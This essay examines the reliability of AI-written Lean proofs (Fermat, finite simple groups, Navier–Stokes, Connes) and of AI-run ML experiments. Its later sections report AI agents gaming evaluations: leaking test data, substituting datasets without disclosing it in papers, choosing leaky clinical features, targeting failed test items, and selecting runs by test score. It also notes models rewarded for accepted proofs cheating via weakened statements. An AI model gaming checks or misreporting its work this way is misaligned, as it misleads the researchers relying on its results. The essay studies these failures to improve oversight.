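Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, and then led the project to formalise his proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability", and he finds reassurance about Lean's foundations in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Most mathematicians regard set theory as the foundation of their subject. Werner showed that set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and that a version of this type theory can be translated back into set theory, provided one adds some assumptions about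 very large infinite sets.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) made the connection tighter. It shows that Lean's theory proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when set theory with those extra assumptions proves it. Such statements cover a large part of mathematics. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore mean a contradiction in a set theory that logicians have studied for decades without finding one. Hales's reassurance about the rules is well founded, but the events of July and August are evidence about the software, whose record is less reassuring.

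### What formal checking has achieved

That same August, Claude was writing the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it, eventually with Richard Taylor's help.

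Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. Humans wrote the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities. For comparison, Hales reports that formalising the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines.

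A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes errors that arose during the work. Before the agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the last morning, an agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another agent had approved, by computing a case that the earlier reviewer had argued was fine. These mistakes could waste time but not make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma, barring a bug.

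At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the agents' platform marked the theorem "proved". One agent warned its human colleagues that this was not yet a complete check. The platform had tested each of roughly 30,000 theorems separately, assuming that any other theorems used in its proof were true. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, both pass this test even though neither is proved. The team therefore recompiled everything from source, matched each proof to its statement, and searched all the dependencies for circular reasoning. The final proof uses only the three standard axioms. It passed the checkers comparator and nanoda, and its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

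Buzzard, who had led the effort to formalise the theorem by hand, checked the code himself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls that his own computer ran out of memory and that he refused to endorse the result until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So a proof that anyone can check in principle may need a computer that few people have. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It confirms a theorem that experts had accepted for thirty years.

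The classification of finite simple groups, which followed in October, was a harder test of the literature. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and the proof that the known list is complete fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents formalised the proof in 24 days and found 96 errors in published papers. The theorem still held, which had been in some doubt because perhaps no one person had read the proof in full. A person still needs to read the definitions behind the formal statement.

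In a similar earlier case, Peter Scholze asked in 2020 for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the theorem with only minor corrections, according to a presentation by Lean's developers. So far, formal checking has mostly shown that experts were right about famous theorems. The benefit should be larger for AI-written proofs that no expert has read. Buzzard notes that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October came with Lean code. This is weak evidence for a larger benefit, because a single sign error invalidated all three.

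### Proving that the checker is correct

One remedy for kernel bugs is to prove that the kernel has none. Paulson recommends HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate" choice. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a formal proof, down to the machine code the computer runs, that it accepts only valid theorems. Kumar is one of its authors, so the Collatz file also promoted an approach in which he has a stake. The drawback is that most AI-produced mathematics, and the library it builds on, is in Lean.

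Lean has since acquired verified kernels of its own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche can never accept a proof of False, which rules out mistakes like the Collatz one. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

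Two weak points remain. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in theory have let a faulty proof through. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, so a compiler bug could make the running program behave differently. Breitner addressed the second by having AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proving that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, and the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

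Since October, a single command, "lake check --paranoid", has checked proofs with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche, con-ron and nanoda. De Moura warns that the current method does not scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and community members are planning libraries of more than a billion lines.

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether these safeguards will be enough. One of them, who has worked in both formal methods and cybersecurity, expects that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator. He also expects that at least two experienced Lean programmers will examine the proof, and that nobody will discover the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. He reasons that AI companies reward models for proofs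 that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat.

His opponent, who writes extensions for Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot the result quickly. An exploit needs unusual commands that a text search can find, and once a proof has been exported as plain data, an investigator can examine it in many ways without running any hostile code. For example, if you write the malformed definition from the Collatz file back out as ordinary Lean, you get an error at once.

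The second bettor has the better case for the kind of proof the bet covers, because a surprising result on a famous problem attracts this sort of attention. The thousands of routine lemmas that AI systems now produce don't attract it, so if one of them exploited a bug, it could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours. For those lemmas, the automatic checks have to catch the bug on their own.

### The order in which to test a Lean file

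Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, lists the quick replies that can dispose of a doubtful proof: the file doesn't compile, it has changed the theorem, or it assumes extra axioms. With the manual's advice on malicious proofs added, a sensible order is this:

1. Compile the file in a sandbox, using a current release of Lean. If it fails, there is nothing further to check.
2. Print the axioms behind the main theorem. Reject the proof if the list includes sorryAx, or anything else beyond the standard three that the author hasn't justified.
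3. Settle the formal statement. Take it from a trusted library, or have someone other than the proof's author write it, and read every definition it uses that does not come from such a library.
4. Run comparator against that statement with all the available kernels, each in its latest version. This also repeats the test of the axioms out of reach of any code in the file that might have tampered with the first list.

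Buzzard checks the statement before he compiles anything. That order is better when the statement is only a line or two long. When it rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, the first two steps take far less effort than reading those definitions, and may save you from having to read them.

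## Whether the formal theorem says what was meant

A Lean file that passes every automatic check proves its formal statement, barring an undiscovered kernel bug. The checks don't show whether the formal statement matches the theorem the author intended, whether the formal proof follows the written one, so that readers can trust the paper as well as the file, or whether the intended theorem was the one mathematicians cared about. A paper can pass on one of these and fail on another.

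### Small changes to a statement

Buzzard's November post on Xena gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake, and anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail.

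A slip can also turn a real theorem into a triviality. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate both outcomes with the extreme value theorem, the general form of the rule that continuous functions reach a largest value on an interval with both endpoints. It applies to any compact set, which on the number line means one that is bounded and closed, as such an interval is. A correct formal version assumes that the set K is compact and contains at least one point, and that f is continuous on K. It then concludes:

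`∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

In words, K contains a point x such that f(y) is at most f(x) for every y in K.

Without the assumption that K contains a point, the formal statement is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Mathematicians often don't write this assumption down, because nobody who states the theorem has the empty set in mind.

Suppose instead that the assumption stays but the two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", change places:

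`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

This statement requires only that for each y, some x has a value at least as large, and choosing x = y always satisfies it. It therefore holds for any function on any set, even if the function has no largest value. Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

So an attempted proof exposes some mistakes and not others. A statement that demands too much is usually false, and no proof of it will compile. A statement that demands too little is easier to prove than the intended theorem, and a model that earns its reward from accepted proofs benefits from the mistake. Mohammad and Sheikh altered statements on purpose and gave them to an automatic prover. It failed to prove, and so exposed, 62% of those with a missing assumption, but only 18% of those with a mistake about types. (In Lean, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 0 if both are whole numbers.)

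In a pilot study reported in a workshop paper, 19% of the statements that an AI system had translated from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original, a problem the paper calls semantic drift. The paper doesn't name the system, and some of its numbers are careless. The abstract attributes a detection rate of 41.2% to Lean's basic type check, but the results section attributes it to the automatic prover. The 19% is best read as a rough figure for one system.

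Research projects may do no better. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, examined 617 pairs of ordinary statements and their Lean translations from six research-level projects. Expert review confirmed defects in 205 pairs (33%). The translation was at fault in 184 and the original statement in 21.

Sometimes the original problem doesn't have a single clear meaning. The question in Erdős Problem 728 is whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. Here n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, and both a and b must be at least some fixed fraction ε of n. Read literally, the problem is trivial, because a = b = n is a solution. Both products then equal n! n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than required.

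Erdős cannot have meant the literal version of the problem, which has a trivial answer. In January 2026 Barreto used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to solve a version that excludes this answer by also requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. A proof of the literal version would also have compiled, so people had to decide which version was worth proving.

### Lean code for a different theorem

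OpenAI's October release contained a plainer mismatch. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is that the multiplicity of a ring, a whole number that measures how badly behaved the ring is at a point, cannot fall when one passes to a certain kind of larger ring. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself.

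OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code alongside the papers, and Buzzard has the impression that some formalisations were unfinished then. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted Buzzard's count, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. A reader who sees "with Lean code" next to a famous conjecture could easily overestimate what the code proves.

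The published figures for how much of the release OpenAI formalised seem to conflict, but they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 45% of 722 | Papers with some Lean code, roughly 325 (Buzzard) |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code (Buzzard) |
| About 252 | Those theorems, minus the 38 or so whose code omits the main result |
| 42% | Results with a complete Lean proof (Leech and colleagues) |

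The 42% is either about 303 of the 722 papers or about 156 of the 372 problems, depending on which it refers to. If each of the 252 theorems comes from a different paper, those papers make up 35% of the release, which is close to the "about a third" that Quanta Magazine reported.

None of these figures shows that the formal statements match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still had not tested it for many of the papers, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

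### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because Mathlib already contains every definition it needs. Human experts have checked those definitions. Other theorems need a lot of new code before anyone can state them. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

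The file that states the classification of finite simple groups draws on over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into no infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom Math's agents managed to prove it.

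The compiled proof is evidence against one sort of error in the definitions. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. But if the code put too much on the list, or defined "simple" too narrowly, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still compile. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

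Comparator does not help here, because whoever wrote its challenge file may have formalised the problem wrongly, as Rute warned in December 2025.

### The dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, a system of symmetries, and two different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this cannot happen when the groups meet two conditions. One, property (T), restricts how a group can act on certain spaces. The other, ICC, requires every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group. OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra, and 37,000 lines of Lean code prove that both groups meet both conditions.

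One day later J. L. Nielsen published a paper calling the disproof invalid. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that Nielsen traced each object in the code back to the mathematics and concluded that one of the two groups meets neither condition. He argues that the group is not ICC because it contains a central element other than the identity, meaning one that commutes with everything. If g is central, then hgh⁻¹ = g for every h, so g has only one conjugate. Nielsen argues that the lemmas in the code concern a transformed version of the group and do not cover that element.

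He offers three possible explanations. The code may define property (T) wrongly, it may prove the condition for only part of the group, or the group in the code may not be the one that OpenAI's accompanying document describes. He did not verify whether the second group is ICC, and he accepts that the lemmas may not cover every element of the final group, depending on how two parts of the construction fit together. The abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 13 September nevertheless concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

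Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compile, but this does not favour either side. Two Lean proofs can contradict each other only if Lean is inconsistent, so his file and OpenAI's almost certainly describe different groups or use different definitions. To settle the matter, a specialist has to compare the definitions of the group, ICC and property (T) in OpenAI's file with the standard ones. If the definitions match, the disproof stands, even if the accompanying document describes the wrong group.

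An objection that leaves three explanations open has not yet identified a faulty definition. It is a good reason to read the definitions, but not enough to overturn the result.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI published both a written proof and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that the code does not verify the written proof.

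They introduce the problem with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proposed proof factors it like this:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This is wrong because at x = 0, p is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof, it returned a proof with the correct factors. The code compiled, but this did not confirm the original argument, which used the wrong factors.

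This happens because the AI system keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one of the mismatches concerns a lemma about a function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma deals with the equation Nφ = F, where N is the rate of change in one fixed direction. It bounds the solution φ, written N⁻¹F, in terms of F and its derivatives. Let ‖G‖ᵣ stand for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The written version and the closest Lean version are:

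‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ (paper)

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ (Lean)

Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution enlarges it by another |k|ᵐ. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the wave's original size to about (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so its final size is at most about (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power −4 instead of −3, so it needs a bound on m + 5 derivatives of F.

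The paper's bound implies the Lean bound, but not the other way round, so the Lean proof does not establish the paper's lemma. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound uses only the size of the velocity in a region, while the Lean version also depends on how sharply the velocity varies there, and its proof takes a different route.

They concede that the theorem holds, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026) agree that there is little doubt about the result, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They add that many of the paired papers and Lean files in the October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

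Such differences hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a mathematician who reads the paper and reuses one of its lemmas, because that lemma may never have passed any check. Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the written proof needs ordinary peer review.

Their paper also proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be right about every possible text. But this is a worst-case result, and a specialist can usually settle the ambiguities in a real paper.

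A formal proof can follow a written one closely. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set five conditions for this in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* The sentences, taken in order, must make up the whole written proof, and each must make a single claim. The formal versions must match those claims and appear in the same order. Any proposition a sentence cites must come before the step that uses it.

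The first example is Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to match the other, and shows that the triangle would then equal a smaller one inside it. A much shorter Lean proof matches the triangle with its own mirror image. The two proofs are interchangeable in Lean, but only the one that follows Euclid's argument tests his reasoning.

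Following Euclid closely through the first three books of the *Elements* exposed at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translation. Mao and colleagues think perfect faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps in the original. Their method also needs human experts to check two of the five conditions, and they tested it on elementary geometry, which is far from the mathematics in the Navier–Stokes paper.

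### The right theorem, but not the interesting one

The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a theorem can match the official problem exactly and still disappoint the people who study it. In one common form, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f an external force such as gravity. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

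Most specialists want to know whether a fluid can blow up from its own motion alone, with no external force (f = 0). But when Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, he included an option, labelled C, that lets the solver choose a force. OpenAI's model constructed a very particular force that makes the fluid blow up.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved". On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the case without a force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, defends it by pointing out that every real fluid is subject to some external force, but according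 to Howlett nothing in the real world resembles the force in the proof.

Comparing the Lean statement with the official text would not have revealed this, because option C is in the official text. Google DeepMind's graders had the same difficulty with many of Aletheia's technically correct solutions to Erdős problems. Judging whether a theorem is interesting requires knowing why people asked the question.

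### Reading the statement with help

The best check on a one-line statement is for an expert to read it. Several groups are trying to make longer statements readable. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the sentence it represents in the paper, and marks any assumption the paper leaves unstated. An author can then confirm the statement without reading the Lean proof. When its developers ran it on their own papers, it proved all 12 results in one as printed. In another, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

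An extra assumption in the Lean version is not always a mistake. The audit procedure in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) separates assumptions that weaken the theorem from those that the mathematics seems to require, such as the assumption in the extreme value theorem that the set is nonempty. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking statistics papers, records errors in the paper separately from errors in the Lean translation. It also labels a proof "conditional" if the proof assumes a result that the paper only cites or asserts, since the difficult part could be in that result.

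Software can also track which results in a paper have a matching Lean theorem, which would have revealed Buzzard's 38 cases. The system in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses an AI model to propose matches and ordinary software to check the proofs. It reported the right status for about 92% of 98 results from three projects. At that rate, it would get about 23 of Buzzard's 290 theorems wrong, so a person would still need to check the important ones.

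### Translating back and testing consequences

Back-translation doesn't require a Lean expert. One AI model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and another compares the result with the original. Mei and Douglas first remove all comments from the code so that the translating model can't copy the author's description of its intended meaning. Using two models also prevents a single model from detecting a discrepancy and then glossing over it.

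In tests by Mohammad and Sheikh, back-translation caught 58.9% of altered statements at a false-alarm rate of 3%. An AI judge that directly compared the two statements caught 63.3%.

Their own method caught 89.6% by testing what a statement implies. For example, the extreme value theorem implies that f(x) = x reaches a largest value on the interval from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, but the version with swapped quantifiers does not. The method generates many such consequences, along with statements that should imply the theorem, and uses an automatic prover to check whether each implication holds. This takes 26 times as much computing as Lean's type check, or 8 times if the method chooses its tests adaptively. An AI judge takes twice as much as the type check.

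Most of these test statements contained errors that software had inserted by fixed rules, and such errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. On 384 statements that an AI system had produced, the method agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge scored 0.58.

The method also missed an error that its developers seem to have misunderstood. A homomorphism is a map that respects the operation of a group, and it is injective if it never sends two elements to the same place. The original theorem was that a group homomorphism is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. This makes the theorem false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a harmless difference of convention. For example, addition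 of natural numbers sends only the pair (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

### Numerical and vacuity tests

A numerical test evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. It can expose a mistake in the original as well as in the translation. In one graduate-level problem, the function f(z) = eᶻ satisfied all the assumptions, and the claimed bound in the simplest interesting case was:

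|1 − (1 + z)| ≤ C|z|²

The left side is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, and no constant is that large for every z near 0. The Lean statement faithfully translated a false theorem. Every AI judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted it, and only the numerical test revealed the error.

Numerical tests apply only to statements that a computer can evaluate, and they can miss isolated exceptions. They also won't reveal when the Lean version covers too few cases, because the formula still holds for the cases it does cover.

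A vacuity test detects theorems that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem has a valid proof but no content. Mei and Douglas's test replaces the conclusion with an unspecified statement and recompiles the proof. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

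A real case prompted this test. A reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral (the points in the complex plane where the function equals 0) in one quarter of the plane, ordered by distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a complete list in increasing order of real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first. The proof still compiled, and every AI judge accepted the statement.

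Mei and Douglas combined the AI checks with both tests and compared this combination with single AI judges on three collections of labelled statements. Each cell below gives the share of accepted statements that were wrong, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Check | Special functions | Undergraduate problems | Graduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 21.4% / 0.6% | 9.2% / 3.3% |
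| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 14.8% / 8.0% | 4.4% / 11.4% |
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 9.2% / 14.7% | 1.9% / 38.4% |

The combined checks passed the fewest wrong statements but rejected many more of the statements labeled correct. Some of those labels were wrong, however. The graduate problems come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, 2026), and experts who reviewed the flagged statements found defects in 61 of the 245 that the collection labels correct. The numerical test had flagged 41 of the 245, and all 41 were defective.

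The results for special functions probably make the method look better than it is, because its developers built that collection themselves and included mistakes from their own project. Both AI judges are older models, so a current one might do better.

### Human audits

Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, leads a group that audited AI-produced proofs from OpenAI, Axiom Math and others. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that the group found many mismatches between papers and code, some in the theorem and some in the method of proof. The group then built HumanLean, a system that aims to produce formal proofs people can read, with explicit assumptions and cited results. It formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

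Nine papers are too few to establish a low error rate. If one paper in four had a mismatch, a random sample of nine would still have none about 8% of the time. The reviewers could also have missed something, as Buzzard did with his own exposition.

De Moura considers mistakes in the statement of a problem serious, but he is less worried when a paper and its code prove the theorem by different arguments, because Lean has verified the theorem either way. He also questions whether another AI tool is the solution. Vechev argues for readable proofs because there are too few experts to check all this material, and they find machine-written code very hard to read.

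## Leaked test data and other errors in AI-run experiments

Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. The code can run without an error message and still produce a score that doesn't mean what the paper claims. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies four faults that have this effect: data leakage, post-hoc selection, badly chosen benchmarks (the standard datasets for comparing methods) and misused metrics (the formulas that turn a model's answers into a score).

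One study tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. The language models inside these systems may have been trained on any well-known dataset, so the researchers invented a new task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Both systems are now old, so the study's design is more useful today than the percentages it reported.

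### How test data leaks

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tuned with information from the test data, so part of its score reflects memorization. Human researchers make this mistake too. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathered 20 papers that documented errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 studies in total. All 20 papers reported leakage.

Test data leaks most simply when the same item is in both the training set and the test set. In one experiment, The AI Scientist drew short arithmetic expressions such as "3+5" at random for both sets and did not remove the duplicates. Its developers noticed this when they reviewed the code, and reported it in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) and again in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). They drew 1,000 training and 200 test expressions in the same way and estimated the overlap at about 57%.

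The 57% figure looks far too low. The digits 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 162 expressions, and 1,000 random draws will include nearly all of them, so more than 99% of the test items should have a copy in the training set. You get 57% if you count each repeated test expression only once but still divide by all 200 test items.

Preprocessing can also leak test data. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 measurements on each of 100 patients, and the outcome to predict is a coin toss. She keeps the 20 measurements that best match the outcome across all 100 patients, and only then sets some patients aside as a test set. With so many measurements, some match by chance, and they match in the test patients too because she used those patients' data to choose them. A model trained on these 20 measurements will score well above 50% on the test set, although none of them can predict a coin toss. She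 should have chosen the measurements using only the training patients.

A related mistake is to use information that would not yet exist when a doctor needs the prediction, such as a record of a drug given only after diagnosis. *LeakBench* (2026) tested AI agents that build clinical risk models and found that they choose such information when doing so raises the score. All four locally run language models did this under both framings of the task.

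Tuning on the test set is harder to spot because it doesn't require copying test items. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test items the small model had failed, then generated training examples aimed at those failures.

Finally, test items may be in a language model's original training data, since many benchmarks are on the internet. When researchers recreated one mathematics benchmark with fresh questions, accuracy fell by up to 8%, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Later training can make the effect larger. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen test items early in training with models that had not. The gains from fine-tuning on ordinary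 examples grew with model size only on the leaked benchmark.

Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether two AI systems would look at the test answers. A model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly then agrees with only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a higher score is suspicious. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71% when the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them.

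In these runs, the systems had tested on part of the dataset, or on a new dataset they had made up, where the reversed labels no longer held the score down. None of the runs had trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run that stayed below the limit, bringing the total to seven of 40 runs. The finished papers often didn't mention the substitution, but it was visible in the code, because the code has to load or generate whatever data it uses.

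### Convenient benchmarks and metrics

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of their task, from very easy to very hard, and listed them in random order under meaningless names. Each system had to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty until the team showed it the best previous score on each version, which revealed the easy ones. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

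Accuracy is high on an easy benchmark, but so is the previous record, so the record is no easier to beat. These choices therefore look more like poor habits than an attempt to make the result look better. The paper shows only the four chosen benchmarks, but the run log also includes the 16 that the system passed over and any reasons it gave.

The metric test used two weighted accuracy scores. One weights each item by its number of different shapes, so an item with four shapes counts four times as much as an item with one, and the other weights items by number of colours in the same way. The team then reversed some labels so that one of the two scores would be lower, and checked which score the systems reported.

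The scores Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one the instructions listed first. When the shape-weighted score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that score was the lower of the two. When the colour-weighted score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the more favourable score, but a system that can switch metrics after seeing the results can still end up with a favourable one. The signs to look for are a metric that the code computes but the paper omits, or one that the instructions require but the code never computes.

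Even a well-chosen metric can give a meaningless score if the code computes it wrongly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they tied. It was scored by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0 for perfect predictions. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function gave no warning and returned 0 for any predictions. An automatic search that keeps the best-scoring program would never replace this one.

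### The best of many runs

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between variants of a method, then test the winner once on a separate test set. In post-hoc selection, the agent instead tests many variants on the test set and reports the one with the best score.

Luo and colleagues found that test scores influenced which experiments both Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 chose. They took sets of five finished experiments in which the best one by training and validation scores also had the best test score. Then they swapped the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score and vice versa. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. Agent Laboratory picked the best experiment in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. It also picked the worst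 experiment in 49.0% of trials after the swap, which it had never done before.

How much this inflates a result is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose every variant is right 80% of the time and the agent tests each one on 1,000 items. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation in a score, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

If chance affects the scores of the 20 variants independently, the luckiest variant scores on average 1.87 standard errors above its true value. That is about 2.4 points, so the agent reports roughly 82.4% for a method that is no better than the other 19.

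In practice the gain is smaller, because all the variants are tested on the same 1,000 items. An unusually hard test set lowers all their scores together, but the selection depends only on the differences between them. If the correlation between the variants' errors is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

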